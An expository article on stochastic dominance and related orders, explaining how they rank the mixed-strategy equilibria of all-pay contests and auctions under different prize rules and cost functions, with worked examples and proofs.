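# First-order and second-order stochastic dominance in comparing the equilibria of contests and auctions

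## Why an equilibrium can be a distribution

Stochastic dominance criteria rank probability distributions by defining exactly what it means for one uncertain quantity to be larger or less risky than another. Economists use them to compare contests and auctions. In a contest, such as a promotion tournament or a research race, people spend effort or money competing for prizes that go to the best performers. An auction awards an object on the basis of bids. The designer of either chooses rules, such as the number of prizes or who pays what, and wants to know how they affect behaviour. Game theorists work this out by finding the equilibrium under each set of rules. In many contests and auctions, the equilibrium is a probability distribution over efforts or bids rather than a single effort or bid, so comparing two sets of rules means comparing two distributions.

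### Games and mixed strategies

A game consists of players, their available strategies, and a payoff for each player that depends on what everyone chooses. Nachbar's *Game Theory Basics I* (2023) begins with Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player such that nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. Rock-Paper-Scissors has no equilibrium in fixed choices. If both players choose rock, either would do better by switching to paper. If one chooses rock and the other paper, the first would do better by switching to scissors.

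Rock-Paper-Scissors does have an equilibrium once players can randomise. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined a mixed strategy as a probability distribution over a player's fixed choices, called pure strategies. A player evaluates a strategy by its expected payoff, the average over the possible outcomes of the randomisation. In equilibrium, both players choose each option with probability 1/3. The equilibrium is symmetric because they use the same strategy.

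The main tool for finding such equilibria is a result in Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), which shows that an equilibrium mixed strategy puts probability only on pure strategies that are best replies to what the others do. The expected payoff of a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs of its pure strategies, so any weight on an inferior one lowers the average. A player who randomises in equilibrium must therefore be indifferent among all the pure strategies that the mixture uses. Suppose a rival plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Rock and scissors then both earn an expected 1/6 and paper earns −1/3, so a best reply never includes paper. All three earn the same only when the rival plays each option a third of the time.

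Because each player is indifferent among the actions they mix over, their own probabilities don't affect their expected payoff. The requirement that the *other* player also be indifferent determines those probabilities.

### A contest with no stable effort

In an all-pay contest, all players bear the cost of their effort, win or lose, and prizes go to players in order of effort. The simplest version has two identical players, one prize worth 1, and a cost equal to effort. The players simultaneously choose efforts of zero or more. The higher effort wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. A player with effort x therefore gets 1 − x if their effort is higher, −x if it is lower, and ½ − x on average if the efforts tie. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) analyses this game with bids in place of efforts, and mentions lobbying, research races and job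 promotion among its applications.

Nash proved that every game with finitely many pure strategies has an equilibrium. His theorem does not cover this contest, because effort can take any value and payoffs jump at a tie, so the equilibrium has to be constructed directly.

No pair of fixed efforts is an equilibrium, because at least one player could always do better by changing effort. If both players choose the same effort x, either could raise the chance of winning from ½ to 1 by adding a tiny amount. If one chooses more than the other, a loser who has chosen a positive effort would do better at zero. If the loser is already at zero, the winner could halve the winning effort and still win.

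So the players must randomise. The cumulative distribution function (cdf) F(x) is the probability that a player's effort is at most x. A few observations determine F in a symmetric equilibrium.

In equilibrium, neither player can choose any single effort with positive probability. If both players chose exactly 0.4 a tenth of the time, either could replace 0.4 with a slightly higher effort. That would turn the coin toss against a rival at exactly 0.4 into a sure win, adding five percentage points to the chance of winning for as little extra effort as the player likes. Ties therefore happen with probability zero.

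The range of efforts that players choose cannot have gaps either. If neither player ever chose an effort between 0.4 and 0.5, choosing 0.5 would take more effort than 0.4 without raising a player's chance of winning, so nobody would choose 0.5 or anything just above it.

Finally, the range must start at zero. The lowest effort in use loses for certain, because the rival's effort is almost surely higher, and a player will accept certain defeat only if it costs nothing. The payoff at the bottom of the range is then 0, and by the indifference condition it must be 0 at every other effort in the range. An effort of x wins when the rival's effort is lower, which happens with probability F(x), so

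F(x) · 1 − x = 0, and hence F(x) = x.

The cdf rises linearly from 0 at zero effort to 1 at an effort of 1, so each player draws effort uniformly from 0 to 1. Against a rival who does this, any effort x between 0 and 1 wins with probability x and costs x, for an expected payoff of zero. An effort above 1 costs more than the prize, so neither player can gain by deviating.

Each player's average effort is ½, so their combined effort averages 1, the full value of the prize. Baye and colleagues prove that with two identical players this is the only equilibrium, symmetric or otherwise.

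The cdf F takes an effort and returns a probability. It is often convenient to use its inverse, the quantile function Q, which takes a probability p and returns the effort below which a share p of the draws lies. In the contest just solved, F(x) = x and Q(p) = p, so the two functions look the same. If the prize is worth 2 instead, effort is uniform from 0 to 2, with F(x) = x/2 and Q(p) = 2p, so doubling the prize doubles the effort at every quantile. For example, a player now exerts at most 0.5 with probability F(0.5) = 0.25, which means that Q(0.25) = 0.5.

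### Fixed rules and private values

Few people roll dice to decide how hard to work, though Nachbar repeats a report that a captain of the submarine USS Lapon used dice to keep his manoeuvres unpredictable. Nachbar also describes interpretations of a mixed strategy in which nobody randomises on purpose. The probabilities may be frequencies in a population of players who each have a fixed habit, or they may be one player's beliefs about another. In a version of the second interpretation due to the game theorist John Harsanyi, each player follows a definite rule but has private information about their own payoffs, so their choice looks random to everyone else.

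Auction theory usually starts from private information of this kind. Three formats matter most for what follows:

- In a first-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, and the losers pay nothing.
- In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, and the losers pay nothing.
- In an all-pay auction the highest bidder wins and every bidder pays their own bid.

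In the private-value model, each bidder knows what the object is worth to them, but only the distribution from which the others' values are drawn. A strategy is a rule that turns a value into a bid. In a second-price auction, the best rule is to bid your value, as Klemperer (2004) explains in *A Survey of Auction Theory*. Bidding less never lowers the price you pay, and risks losing an object you would have bought at a profit. Bidding more changes the outcome only when it makes you win at a price above your value.

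In the other two formats, bidders bid less than their values. Amann and Leininger (1996), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information*, study two bidders whose values are drawn independently. When both values are uniform from 0 to 1, a bidder with value v bids v²/2 in the all-pay auction. To see why, suppose the rival follows this rule and you bid w²/2, the bid of someone with value w. You win when the rival's value is below w, which has probability w, so your expected payoff is vw − w²/2. This is largest at w = v. In the first-price auction, the equilibrium bid is the rival's average value given that it is below yours, which here is v/2.

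In these auctions, a bidder's value determines their bid. A bidder with value 0.6 in the all-pay auction, for example, always bids 0.18. But the seller and the rival don't know that value, so they face a distribution of bids. An all-pay bid is at most x when the value is at most √(2x), so with uniform values the bids have cdf F(x) = √(2x) on the range from 0 to ½. The quantile function, Q(p) = p²/2, is the same as the bidding rule because the bidder at quantile p has value p. First-price bids are uniform from 0 to ½, and second-price bids are uniform from 0 to 1.

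The two sources of distributions are closely related. Amann and Leininger also consider values with the cdf vᵐ. A larger m concentrates values near 1, so each bidder is less uncertain about the rival's value. The all-pay bids then have the cdf ((m + 1)x/m) raised to the power m/(m + 1), on the range from 0 to m/(m + 1). For m = 1 this is the square-root formula above, with an average bid of 1/6. For m = 10 the average bid is about 0.43. As m grows without limit, the distribution of bids approaches the uniform distribution from 0 to 1, which is the mixed equilibrium of the contest in which both players know the prize is worth 1. Amann and Leininger prove the same convergence for general distributions of values. So one can take the mixed equilibrium of a contest literally, or as an approximation to a situation in which contestants have slight, private differences and none of them randomizes.

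### What it means for effort to go up

An organiser with a prize budget of 1 can choose between two rules for a contest among three identical players, whose cost equals their effort, as before. The winner-take-all rule gives the whole budget to first place. The equal-except-last rule gives ½ each to first and second place and nothing to last place.

The indifference argument gives the equilibrium in both cases, and extending it gives the formula for any number of players and prizes. With one prize, a player who exerts effort x beats both rivals with probability F(x)². Setting F(x)² − x = 0 gives F(x) = √x and Q(p) = p², with effort ranging from 0 to 1. With two equal prizes, a player gets ½ unless both rivals exert more effort. Setting ½[1 − (1 − F(x))²] − x = 0 gives Q(p) = p − p²/2, with effort ranging from 0 to ½.

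With three or more players, assuming symmetry excludes some equilibria. Baye and colleagues found that the single-prize contest has a continuum of asymmetric equilibria as well as a unique symmetric one. In one asymmetric equilibrium with three players, one player always exerts zero effort while the other two draw their efforts uniformly from 0 to 1. Total effort averages 1, as in the symmetric equilibrium, but the highest effort averages 2/3 rather than 3/5. Work on prize design mostly compares symmetric equilibria, as *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) does, and the figures below do the same.

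| | Winner-take-all | Equal-except-last |
|---|---|---|
| Average effort per player | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Median effort | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Highest of the three efforts, on average | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Lowest of the three efforts, on average | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The last two rows are averages of Q(p), with weight 3p² for the highest of three independent draws and 3(1 − p)² for the lowest.

The averages in the first row agree for a reason. Equilibrium payoffs are zero under both rules, so each player's expected cost equals their expected winnings. By symmetry those winnings are a third of the budget, however the organiser divides it. Kim and colleagues state this condition for any prize schedule that leaves last place with nothing. Here cost and effort are the same thing, so average effort cannot move. (When cost is a curved function of effort, it can.)

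Whether the switch from equal-except-last to winner-take-all raised effort depends on how effort is measured. A firm paying for total output would see no change on average. The sponsor of a design competition who will build only the best entry would see the expected highest effort rise by a third, from 0.45 to 0.60. A manager who needs every member of a team to reach some minimum would see the expected lowest effort halve. These results differ because the quantile functions cross at p = 2/3, where both equal 4/9. The single prize lowers effort below that point and raises it above. Doubling the prize in the two-player contest raised effort at every quantile, so the firm, the sponsor and the manager would all have seen an increase. When the quantile functions before and after a rule change cross, "effort went up" has no meaning until someone specifies which features of the distribution count.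 The stochastic orders do this by requiring a whole class of measures to agree.

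## Four ways to say that one distribution is larger or riskier

Let X and Y be two uncertain quantities, such as a player's effort under two sets of rules, and let g(x) be the value that someone places on an outcome x. That person does at least as well under X if E[g(X)] ≥ E[g(Y)], where E is the expected value. An analyst rarely knows g exactly but often knows its shape. For example, a firm may want more effort but value each extra unit less than the one before. A stochastic order ranks X above Y when the inequality holds for every g of a stated shape.

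An increasing function never falls as x rises. The slope of a concave function, such as √x, never rises as x rises, and the slope of a convex function, such as x², never falls. A straight line is both concave and convex. When g measures how much a person values money, economists call it a utility function. A person with a concave utility function is risk-averse, meaning that they never prefer a gamble to receiving its average for certain.

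Hadar and Russell, and independently Hanoch and Levy, published rules for comparing uncertain prospects in this way in 1969. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, worked out what greater risk means when two distributions have the same average. The standard mathematical reference is *Stochastic Orders*, by Shaked and Shanthikumar.

### Definitions and tests

X has cdf F and quantile function Q, and Y has cdf G and quantile function R. Both means are finite. X ranks above Y in each order under the following conditions.

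| Order | E[g(X)] ≥ E[g(Y)] for every g that is | Test on cdfs | Test on quantile functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order dominance | increasing | F(x) ≤ G(x) at every x | Q(p) ≥ R(p) at every p |
| Second-order dominance | increasing and concave | ∫F ≤ ∫G from −∞ to x, for every x | ∫Q ≥ ∫R from 0 to p, for every p |
| Increasing convex order | increasing and convex | ∫(1 − F) ≥ ∫(1 − G) from x to ∞, for every x | ∫Q ≥ ∫R from p to 1, for every p |
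| Convex order | convex | the increasing convex test, with equal means | the increasing convex test, with equal means |

The tests work because each class of functions can be built from simpler functions. For increasing functions, these are steps, which equal 0 up to a threshold t and 1 above it. The expected value of a step is the probability of exceeding t, or 1 − F(t). A sum of steps with different heights and thresholds can approximate any increasing function, up to a constant. So if X is at least as likely as Y to exceed each threshold, every increasing function has at least as high an expected value under X as under Y.

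Increasing concave functions are built from functions of the form min(x, t), which rise with x up to t and are flat after that. A client who can use only t units of output values output this way. If X is never negative, E[min(X, t)] equals t minus the area under its cdf F between 0 and t, so this expectation is higher when the area is smaller.

For a smooth g on a range from a to b, integrating by parts twice gives a direct proof. Let T(x) be the integral of G − F from a to x. Then

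E[g(X)] − E[g(Y)] = g′(b)T(b) − ∫ g″(x)T(x) dx.

If g is increasing and concave and T is never negative, both terms on the right are nonnegative. HET Website's *Riskiness*, a teaching page on these comparisons, follows the same steps but sets T(b) to zero. T(b) is the difference between the two means, so its proof covers only distributions with equal means, although the result holds without that restriction.

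Increasing convex functions are built from functions of the form max(x − t, 0), the amount by which x exceeds t. The expected value E[max(X − t, 0)] is the area between the cdf of X and 1 to the right of t. This quantity is familiar in insurance, as Belzunce (2010) explains in *An Introduction to the Theory of Stochastic Orders*. Under a stop-loss contract, a reinsurer pays the part of a loss X above t, so this is the reinsurer's expected cost.

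In the quantile test for second-order dominance, dividing the integral of Q from 0 to p by p gives the average of the worst share p of outcomes. X must therefore have at least as high an average as Y over the worst tenth of outcomes, the worst half, and every other such share. The increasing convex order requires the same of the best tenth, the best half and so on. This agrees with the cdf test. E[max(X − t, 0)] is the largest value, over all p, of the integral of Q(s) − t from p to 1, reached by starting the integral where Q rises above t. Higher upper-tail integrals of Q therefore mean a higher expected excess over every t. The converse holds because the integral of Q from p to 1 is the smallest value of (1 − p)t + E[max(X − t, 0)] over all t.

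Two distributions can be ranked in the convex order only if their means are equal, because x and −x are both convex. With equal means, a higher average over the best outcomes is equivalent to a lower average over the worst, so the upper-tail and lower-tail tests coincide. Leskelä and Vihola (2014), in *Conditional convex orders and measurable martingale couplings*, show that X is above Y in the convex order exactly when X's expected distance from every point t is at least as large as Y's, or E|X − t| ≥ E|Y − t|.

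### Three lotteries

Three lotteries are enough to distinguish the orders. The first pays 1 for sure, the second pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the third pays 0 or 3 with equal probability.

| | 1 for sure | 0 or 2 | 0 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| E[min(x, 1)] | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E[max(x − 1, 0)] | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

A lottery that pays 0 or 3 with equal probability first-order dominates one that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, because one outcome is better and the other is the same. The 0-or-2 lottery has the same mean as a sure payment of 1 and is larger in the convex order. Every risk-averse person at least weakly prefers the sure 1, so it second-order dominates the 0-or-2 lottery.

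Neither the sure 1 nor 0-or-3 first-order dominates the other. Their cdfs cross, because 0-or-3 is more likely to pay less than 1 and also more likely to pay more. Neither second-order dominates the other either, because people with increasing, concave utility functions can disagree about which is better. Someone with utility min(x, 1) prefers the sure 1, and someone with utility x prefers 0-or-3. With utility xᵃ, the sure 1 has expected utility 1 and 0-or-3 has expected utility 3ᵃ/2, so the preference switches when a is about 0.63.

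The increasing convex order does rank this pair, with 0-or-3 above the sure 1. For t between 0 and 1, the expected excess over t is (3 − t)/2 for 0-or-3 and 1 − t for the sure 1, so the difference is (1 + t)/2. For t below 0, the difference is 0.5, the gap between the means. For t above 1, the sure 1 has no excess, so the difference cannot be negative. Anyone with an increasing convex g therefore prefers 0-or-3.

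### Implications, signs and names

First-order dominance implies both second-order dominance and the increasing convex order, since each uses only some of the increasing functions. In all three orders, the higher-ranked distribution has at least as high a mean. If X is above Y in the convex order, then X is also above Y in the increasing convex order, and Y second-order dominates X. When the means are equal, these three statements are equivalent.

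One distribution can dominate another in both the second-order sense and the increasing convex order without first-order dominating it. Suppose X is 2, 2 or 8 with equal odds, and Y is 0, 3 or 6 with equal odds. Adding the outcomes from the lowest up gives 2, 4 and 12 for X and 0, 3 and 9 for Y, so X second-order dominates Y. Adding from the highest down gives 8, 10 and 12 for X and 6, 9 and 9 for Y, so X is also larger in the increasing convex order. But X does not first-order dominate Y, because its middle outcome is 2 and Y's is 3.

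Second-order dominance and the increasing convex order exchange roles when gains become losses. If g(x) is increasing and concave, then −g(−x) is increasing and convex, so X dominates Y in the second-order sense exactly when −Y is above −X in the increasing convex order. For example, a sure gain of 1 dominates an even chance of gaining 0 or 2, and an even chance of losing 0 or 2 is above a sure loss of 1 in the increasing convex order. This order appears often in actuarial work because a risk-averse insurer dislikes losses that are higher in it. De la Cal and Cárcamo (2006), in *Stochastic orders and majorization of mean order statistics*, note that it is also called the stop-loss order and that economists call the increasing concave order second-order stochastic dominance.

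Some writers call any comparison of risk "second-order", whether they mean the increasing concave order, the increasing convex order or the convex order. These orders can rank the same two distributions in opposite ways, since a mean-preserving spread moves a distribution up in the convex and increasing convex orders but down in the increasing concave order. Rothschild and Stiglitz work with all concave functions, not only increasing ones, so their order compares only distributions with equal means. Contest papers often use the broader definition, which allows the means to differ. For example, Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2022), in *Contests to Incentivize a Target Group*, define second-order dominance by the area under the cdf and mention a mean-preserving spread as one sufficient condition.

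Calling the second-order dominant distribution "less risky" can mislead, because it may have the higher variance. HET Website nevertheless describes the purpose of the criterion as ranking distributions by riskiness. Doubling the prize in the two-player contest doubled effort at every quantile, so the new distribution first-order dominates the old one, and therefore also second-order dominates it, although its variance is four times as high. A large enough increase in every outcome outweighs any increase in spread. Similarly, a distribution can rise in the increasing convex order while becoming less variable. For example, a certain outcome of 3 ranks above an outcome of either 0 or 2 in that order. Only the convex order isolates risk, because it compares distributions with the same mean.

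### Upward shifts and spreads

The orders can also be understood through how one distribution could turn into the other. A coupling constructs two random quantities together while giving each its own specified distribution. For first-order dominance, if a single p is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, then X = Q(p) and Y = R(p) have the right distributions, and X is always at least Y. The coupling is only a mathematical device, since in an actual comparison of two contests nothing links a high draw under one set of rules to a high draw under the other.

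If X is larger than Y in the convex order, the two can be coupled so that X is Y plus noise. The noise may depend on Y, but it averages zero given any value of Y, so the expected value of X given Y is Y, written E[X | Y] = Y. For example, replacing a certain value of 1 with an equal chance of 0 or 2 adds noise of +1 or −1.

Strassen (1965), in *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals*, proved that such a coupling exists whenever the convex order holds. The converse follows easily from Jensen's inequality. Given Y = y, X has mean y, so E[g(X) | Y = y] ≥ g(y) for any convex function g. Averaging over y gives E[g(X)] ≥ E[g(Y)]. Existence is harder to prove because one must show that suitable noise exists for every pair of distributions in convex order.

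Rothschild and Stiglitz built the noise in small steps called mean-preserving spreads. Each spread moves some probability from the middle of a distribution down and some up, without changing the mean. If both distributions have finitely many outcomes and pass the convex-order test, the cdf of the riskier one minus the cdf of the safer one is a step function. Its first non-zero stretch is positive, and a negative stretch follows somewhere after it. Rothschild and Stiglitz use one spread to cancel equal areas from the first positive and first negative stretches. This eliminates at least one of the two stretches, so repeating it produces the riskier distribution in finitely many steps. Limits of such sequences cover other distributions on a bounded range.

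They concluded that when X and Y have the same mean, three ways of saying that Y is riskier than X are equivalent: Y equals X plus noise, every risk-averse person weakly prefers X to Y, and the distribution of Y can be obtained from that of X by a sequence of spreads or as a limit of such sequences.

After a sequence of spreads, the new cdf can cross the old one several times. For example, suppose a distribution gives 1 or 5 at equal odds, and the 1 is spread to 0 or 2 and the 5 to 4 or 6, also at equal odds. The new distribution puts a quarter of the probability on each of 0, 2, 4 and 6. Its cdf is above the old one between 0 and 1, below it between 1 and 2, above it between 4 and 5, and below it between 5 and 6. HET Website is therefore wrong to treat a single crossing as a property of all mean-preserving increases in spread.

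Variance gives a different ranking, as Rothschild and Stiglitz stressed. It can compare any two distributions with equal means and finite variances, whereas the convex order leaves many such pairs unranked. In an example from de la Cal and Cárcamo, one quantity is −¾ or ¾ with equal odds, and the other is −1, 0 or 1 with equal odds. Both average zero, and the three-point distribution has the higher variance, 2/3 against 9/16. But its average distance from zero is only 2/3, against 3/4 for the two-point distribution, so someone with the concave utility −|x| would choose it despite its higher variance.

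Rothschild and Stiglitz also showed that concave functions are the only ones for which no spread raises the expected value. If a smooth g is neither concave nor convex, some spreads raise its expected value and others lower it, so we cannot tell which of two distributions has the higher E[g] just from knowing which is more spread out.

The increasing convex order combines a spread with an upward shift. By Strassen's theorem for this order, X is above Y exactly when a coupling exists with E[X | Y] ≥ Y. *Stability of the shadow projection and the left-curtain coupling* (2014) uses the conditional average M = E[X | Y] as an intermediate step. M is always at least Y, so M dominates Y in the first-order sense. X is M plus noise that averages zero, so X is above M in the convex order. For example, a sure outcome of 1 can be raised to 1.5 and then spread into an equal chance of 0 or 3. Reversing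 signs shows that if X dominates Y in the second-order sense, lowering some outcomes of X and then adding noise that averages zero produces Y.

These results ordinarily require finite means. *Martingale representations without finite or well-defined mean* (Côté, Hu and Wang, 2026) extends the theorem for the convex order to any pair of distributions on the real line, in a version that allows the conditional average to depend on more information than the value of Y. A distribution whose mean is undefined, such as the Cauchy distribution, is above every other distribution in the convex order. Infinite or undefined means seldom arise in contests with a fixed budget, because nobody willingly spends more than the largest prize.

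### When two cdfs cross once

Checking an integral at every x or p can be tedious. If the two cdfs cross only once, comparing the means is enough.

Suppose F is at or above G below some point c, and at or below G beyond it. X then has more probability at both extremes. The single-crossing test has two parts:

- If E[X] ≥ E[Y], then X is above Y in the increasing convex order.
- If E[Y] ≥ E[X], then Y dominates X in the second-order sense.

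To prove the first part, let D(t) = E[max(X − t, 0)] − E[max(Y − t, 0)], which equals the integral of G − F from t to infinity. When t is at least c, the integrand is never negative, so D(t) ≥ 0. Below c, G − F is zero or negative, so D(t) falls or stays constant as t decreases. Its limit as t goes to minus infinity is E[X] − E[Y], which is at least zero by assumption, so D(t) ≥ 0 for t below c as well.

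For the second part, let L(t) be the integral of F − G from minus infinity to t. L rises until c, then falls towards E[Y] − E[X], so it stays at or above zero if Y's mean is at least as high as X's. This is the cdf test for Y to dominate X. If the means are equal, both parts apply and X is above Y in the convex order. If they differ, only one of the two rankings can hold, since each requires the higher-ranked distribution to have at least as high a mean.

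Denuit and Mesfioui (2012), in *A sufficient condition of crossing-type for the bivariate orthant convex order*, call the first part the Karlin–Novikoff cut-criterion, after Karlin and Novikoff (1963), *Generalized Convex Inequalities*. Belzunce's version mistakenly omits the condition on the means. For example, suppose one gamble pays 0 or 1.5 with equal probability and the alternative is a sure payment of 1. The cdfs cross once, and the gamble has more probability above the crossing point, but its mean is 0.75. The gamble cannot be larger in the increasing convex order, because g(x) = x is increasing and convex and has a lower expected value under the gamble.

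Belzunce's own example meets the condition. Two kinds of device survive beyond time x with probabilities exp(−√x) and exp(−x³). By time 0.5, about half of the first kind have failed, compared with 12% of the second. At time 2, 24% of the first kind still work, but almost none of the second do. The survival probabilities cross only at time 1, and the mean lifetimes are 2 and about 0.89. The first kind is therefore above the second in the increasing convex order, although the second is the better choice for a buyer who needs a device to last until time 0.5.

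The test also works with quantile functions, which cross once whenever the cdfs do. In the three-player contests, the quantile functions under the two prize rules cross once and average effort is the same, so effort under winner-take-all is larger in the convex order.

### The best and worst of several draws

If n players draw their efforts independently from a distribution with quantile function Q, the expected highest effort is the integral of n·pⁿ⁻¹·Q(p) from 0 to 1. The weights rise with p, so high quantiles count for most. For n of two or more, one can rewrite this as

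E[highest] = ∫ n(n − 1)uⁿ⁻² · [∫ Q(p) dp from u to 1] du,

with u running from 0 to 1. The inner integral is the upper-tail quantity in the test for the increasing convex order. Moving up in that order raises it, or leaves it unchanged, at every u, and so cannot lower the expected highest draw.

The expected lowest draw gives quantile p the weight n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls with p. The same rearrangement turns it into

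E[lowest] = ∫ n(n − 1)(1 − u)ⁿ⁻² · [∫ Q(p) dp from 0 to u] du.

The inner integral here is the lower-tail quantity in the test for second-order dominance. If X second-order dominates Y, the expected lowest draw from X is at least as high as that from Y. A mean-preserving spread therefore cannot lower the expected highest draw or raise the expected lowest. In the three-player contests, for example, the spread created by the single prize raised the expected highest draw and lowered the expected lowest.

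With two draws from each of the small lotteries, the averages are as follows.

| | 1 for sure | 0 or 2 | 0 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher of two draws | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Lower of two draws | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The 0-or-3 distribution has a higher mean and a higher expected maximum than the sure 1, but a lower expected minimum. Its expected maximum and expected minimum are both higher than those of 0-or-2, as first-order dominance guarantees.

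The effect of a spread on the middle ranks is less predictable, and the expected second-highest of three draws can rise or fall. If a sure 1 is spread into 0 with probability 2/3 and 3 with probability 1/3, the second-highest draw averages 7/9. If it is instead spread into 0 with probability 1/3 and 1.5 with probability 2/3, the average is 10/9. This matters in a second-price auction because the price is the second-highest bid.

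Comparing expected maxima alone also does not establish the increasing convex order. In de la Cal and Cárcamo's example, the uniform distribution on −1, 0 and 1 has a higher expected maximum than the uniform distribution on −¾ and ¾ for every number of draws from two upwards. With two draws, the expected maxima are 0.44 and 0.375. Yet the two distributions are not comparable in the convex order, because the ranking can reverse when one averages more than the single best draw. The best 50 of 100 draws average about 0.67 for the three-point distribution and 0.69 for the two-point one.

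De la Cal and Cárcamo proved that X is above Y in the increasing convex order exactly when, for every sample size n and every k up to n, the expected total of the k best draws is at least as high under X. The convex order also requires the expected total of all n draws to be equal under X and Y. An organiser who takes the best k of n entries and values them by their sum therefore never loses on average when the distribution of entries moves up in the increasing convex order. If the organiser takes the worst k instead, the same guarantee holds for a move up in second-order dominance.

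## When the curvature of costs matters

The contests solved so far assume that cost equals effort, but often it does not. The tenth hour of work in a day is harder than the first, which makes cost a convex function of effort. A researcher who has to build a laboratory before running any experiments faces a cost that is closer to concave, because early progress costs more than later progress. Players in an all-pay contest spend the same amounts in equilibrium whatever the cost function is, so spending under two prize rules needs to be compared only once. The stochastic order that ranks spending under the two rules then determines which cost functions could reverse a comparison of effort.

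### The equilibrium for any cost function

Suppose n identical players choose efforts simultaneously. Effort x costs c(x), where c is continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero effort. The player with the k-th highest effort wins vₖ. As before, the prizes never rise from one rank to the next, they sum to one, and the last prize is zero.

Consider a player who beats each rival independently with probability q. To finish k-th, this player must beat n − k rivals and lose to the other k − 1. For any particular split of the rivals, that has probability qⁿ⁻ᵏ(1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹, and there are C(n − 1, k − 1) ways to choose the k − 1 rivals who finish ahead. The player's expected prize is therefore

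Φ(q) = Σ C(n − 1, k − 1) · qⁿ⁻ᵏ · (1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹ · vₖ,

summed over k from 1 to n. This is the benefit function. With three players it equals v₁q² + 2v₂q(1 − q).

Φ rises from 0 at q = 0, where the player is sure to finish last, to v₁ at q = 1. It rises throughout because it equals the sum of the gaps between successive prizes, vₖ − vₖ₊₁, each multiplied by the probability of finishing k-th or better, and these probabilities all increase with q.

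As in the two-player contest, ties have probability zero and every effort in the range earns an expected payoff of zero. If F is the cdf of effort, a player who exerts x beats each rival with probability F(x), and hence

Φ(F(x)) = c(x), so F(x) = Φ⁻¹(c(x)) and Q(p) = c⁻¹(Φ(p)).

The highest effort players choose costs exactly v₁, the value of first prize. Kim and colleagues note that this is the only symmetric equilibrium.

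### From effort to spending

A player's spending is S = c(X), where X is effort. To draw an effort from the equilibrium distribution, draw U uniformly from 0 to 1 and set X = Q(U). Then

S = c(c⁻¹(Φ(U))) = Φ(U).

The distribution of spending, which has quantile function Φ, depends only on the prizes and the number of players, not on the cost function c. Identical players rank the same by spending as by effort, so we can treat the contest as a game in which players choose how much to spend, and c does not appear in that game.

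Average spending is 1/n, each player's expected share of the budget.

Let h be the inverse of c, so that h(s) is the effort produced by spending s. If c is convex, h is concave, because each further unit of spending produces less additional effort; if c is concave, h is convex. Expected effort is E[h(S)].

In the three-player contest, spending is U² under winner-take-all and U − U²/2 under equal-except-last. Expected effort per player for three cost functions is then:

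| Cost of effort x | Winner-take-all | Equal-except-last |
|---|---|---|
| x² (convex) | 0.500 | 0.555 |
| x (linear) | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| √x (concave) | 0.200 | 0.133 |

Each player spends a third on average in all six cases. This spending produces more effort under equal-except-last when costs are convex, because extreme spending is then wasteful, and more under winner-take-all when costs are concave.

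### Which orders survive a change of scale

Converting spending into effort is a change of scale, so whether a ranking of spending also holds for effort depends on how the conversion function composes with the functions that define the ranking.

Increasing transformations preserve first-order dominance. Suppose S first-order dominates T, and h is increasing. For any increasing g, the function g(h(s)) is also increasing, so E[g(h(S))] ≥ E[g(h(T))]. Therefore h(S) first-order dominates h(T).

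Any increasing concave change of scale h preserves second-order dominance, because composing two increasing concave functions gives another. Likewise, any increasing convex h preserves the increasing convex order. Only an affine h preserves the convex order, because that order requires equal means, and some distributions that were ranked will have different means if h is curved.

Second-order dominance in spending does not guarantee higher average effort when effort is a convex function of spending. Suppose effort x costs √x, so spending s buys s² units of effort. Compare spending 1.1 for sure with an even chance of spending 0 or 2. The sure amount has the higher mean, 1.1 against 1, and second-order dominates the gamble. But it buys only 1.21 units of effort, while the gamble buys an average of 2, from an even chance of 0 or 4.

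A concave change of scale can undo a ranking in the increasing convex order. For example, an even chance of 0 or 3 ranks above a sure 1. Taking square roots lowers the gamble's mean to about 0.87 but leaves the sure amount at 1, so the gamble no longer ranks higher.

### A rule for expected effort

Let S and T be the equilibrium spending under two sets of contest rules, with neither distribution depending on the cost function. Expected effort is at least as high under the rules that produce S:

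- for every increasing cost function exactly when S first-order dominates T;
- for every convex cost function exactly when S second-order dominates T;
- for every concave cost function exactly when S is above T in the increasing convex order.

One direction follows from the definitions of the orders. Expected effort is E[h(S)] or E[h(T)]. All the cost functions here are increasing, so h is increasing too, and it is concave when the cost is convex and convex when the cost is concave.

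The other direction requires a cost function that reverses the comparison whenever the order fails. The simple functions that underlie each order provide one.

Suppose S does not second-order dominate T. Then E[min(S, t)] < E[min(T, t)] for some t. Consider a cost function whose inverse is h(s) = min(s, t) + εs, where ε is small and positive. The term εs makes h strictly increasing, as the inverse of a cost function must be. Effort costs slightly less than one per unit until spending reaches t, and 1/ε per unit after that. This cost function is convex and describes a worker with nearly fixed capacity. Because average spending is finite, a small enough ε preserves the inequality, so expected effort is lower under S.

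If S is not above T in the increasing convex order, then E[max(S − t, 0)] < E[max(T − t, 0)] for some t, and h(s) = max(s − t, 0) + εs gives E[h(S)] < E[h(T)] for small enough ε > 0. With this h, the first t that a player spends produces almost no effort, and each further unit spent produces about one unit of effort. The cost function is therefore concave, and t is in effect a set-up cost.

If S does not first-order dominate T, there is a threshold t that S is less likely than T to exceed. Let h rise steeply by one unit just above t, as if players made a breakthrough there, and by only ε per unit of spending elsewhere. When ε is small, expected effort is close to the probability that spending exceeds t, so it is lower under S.

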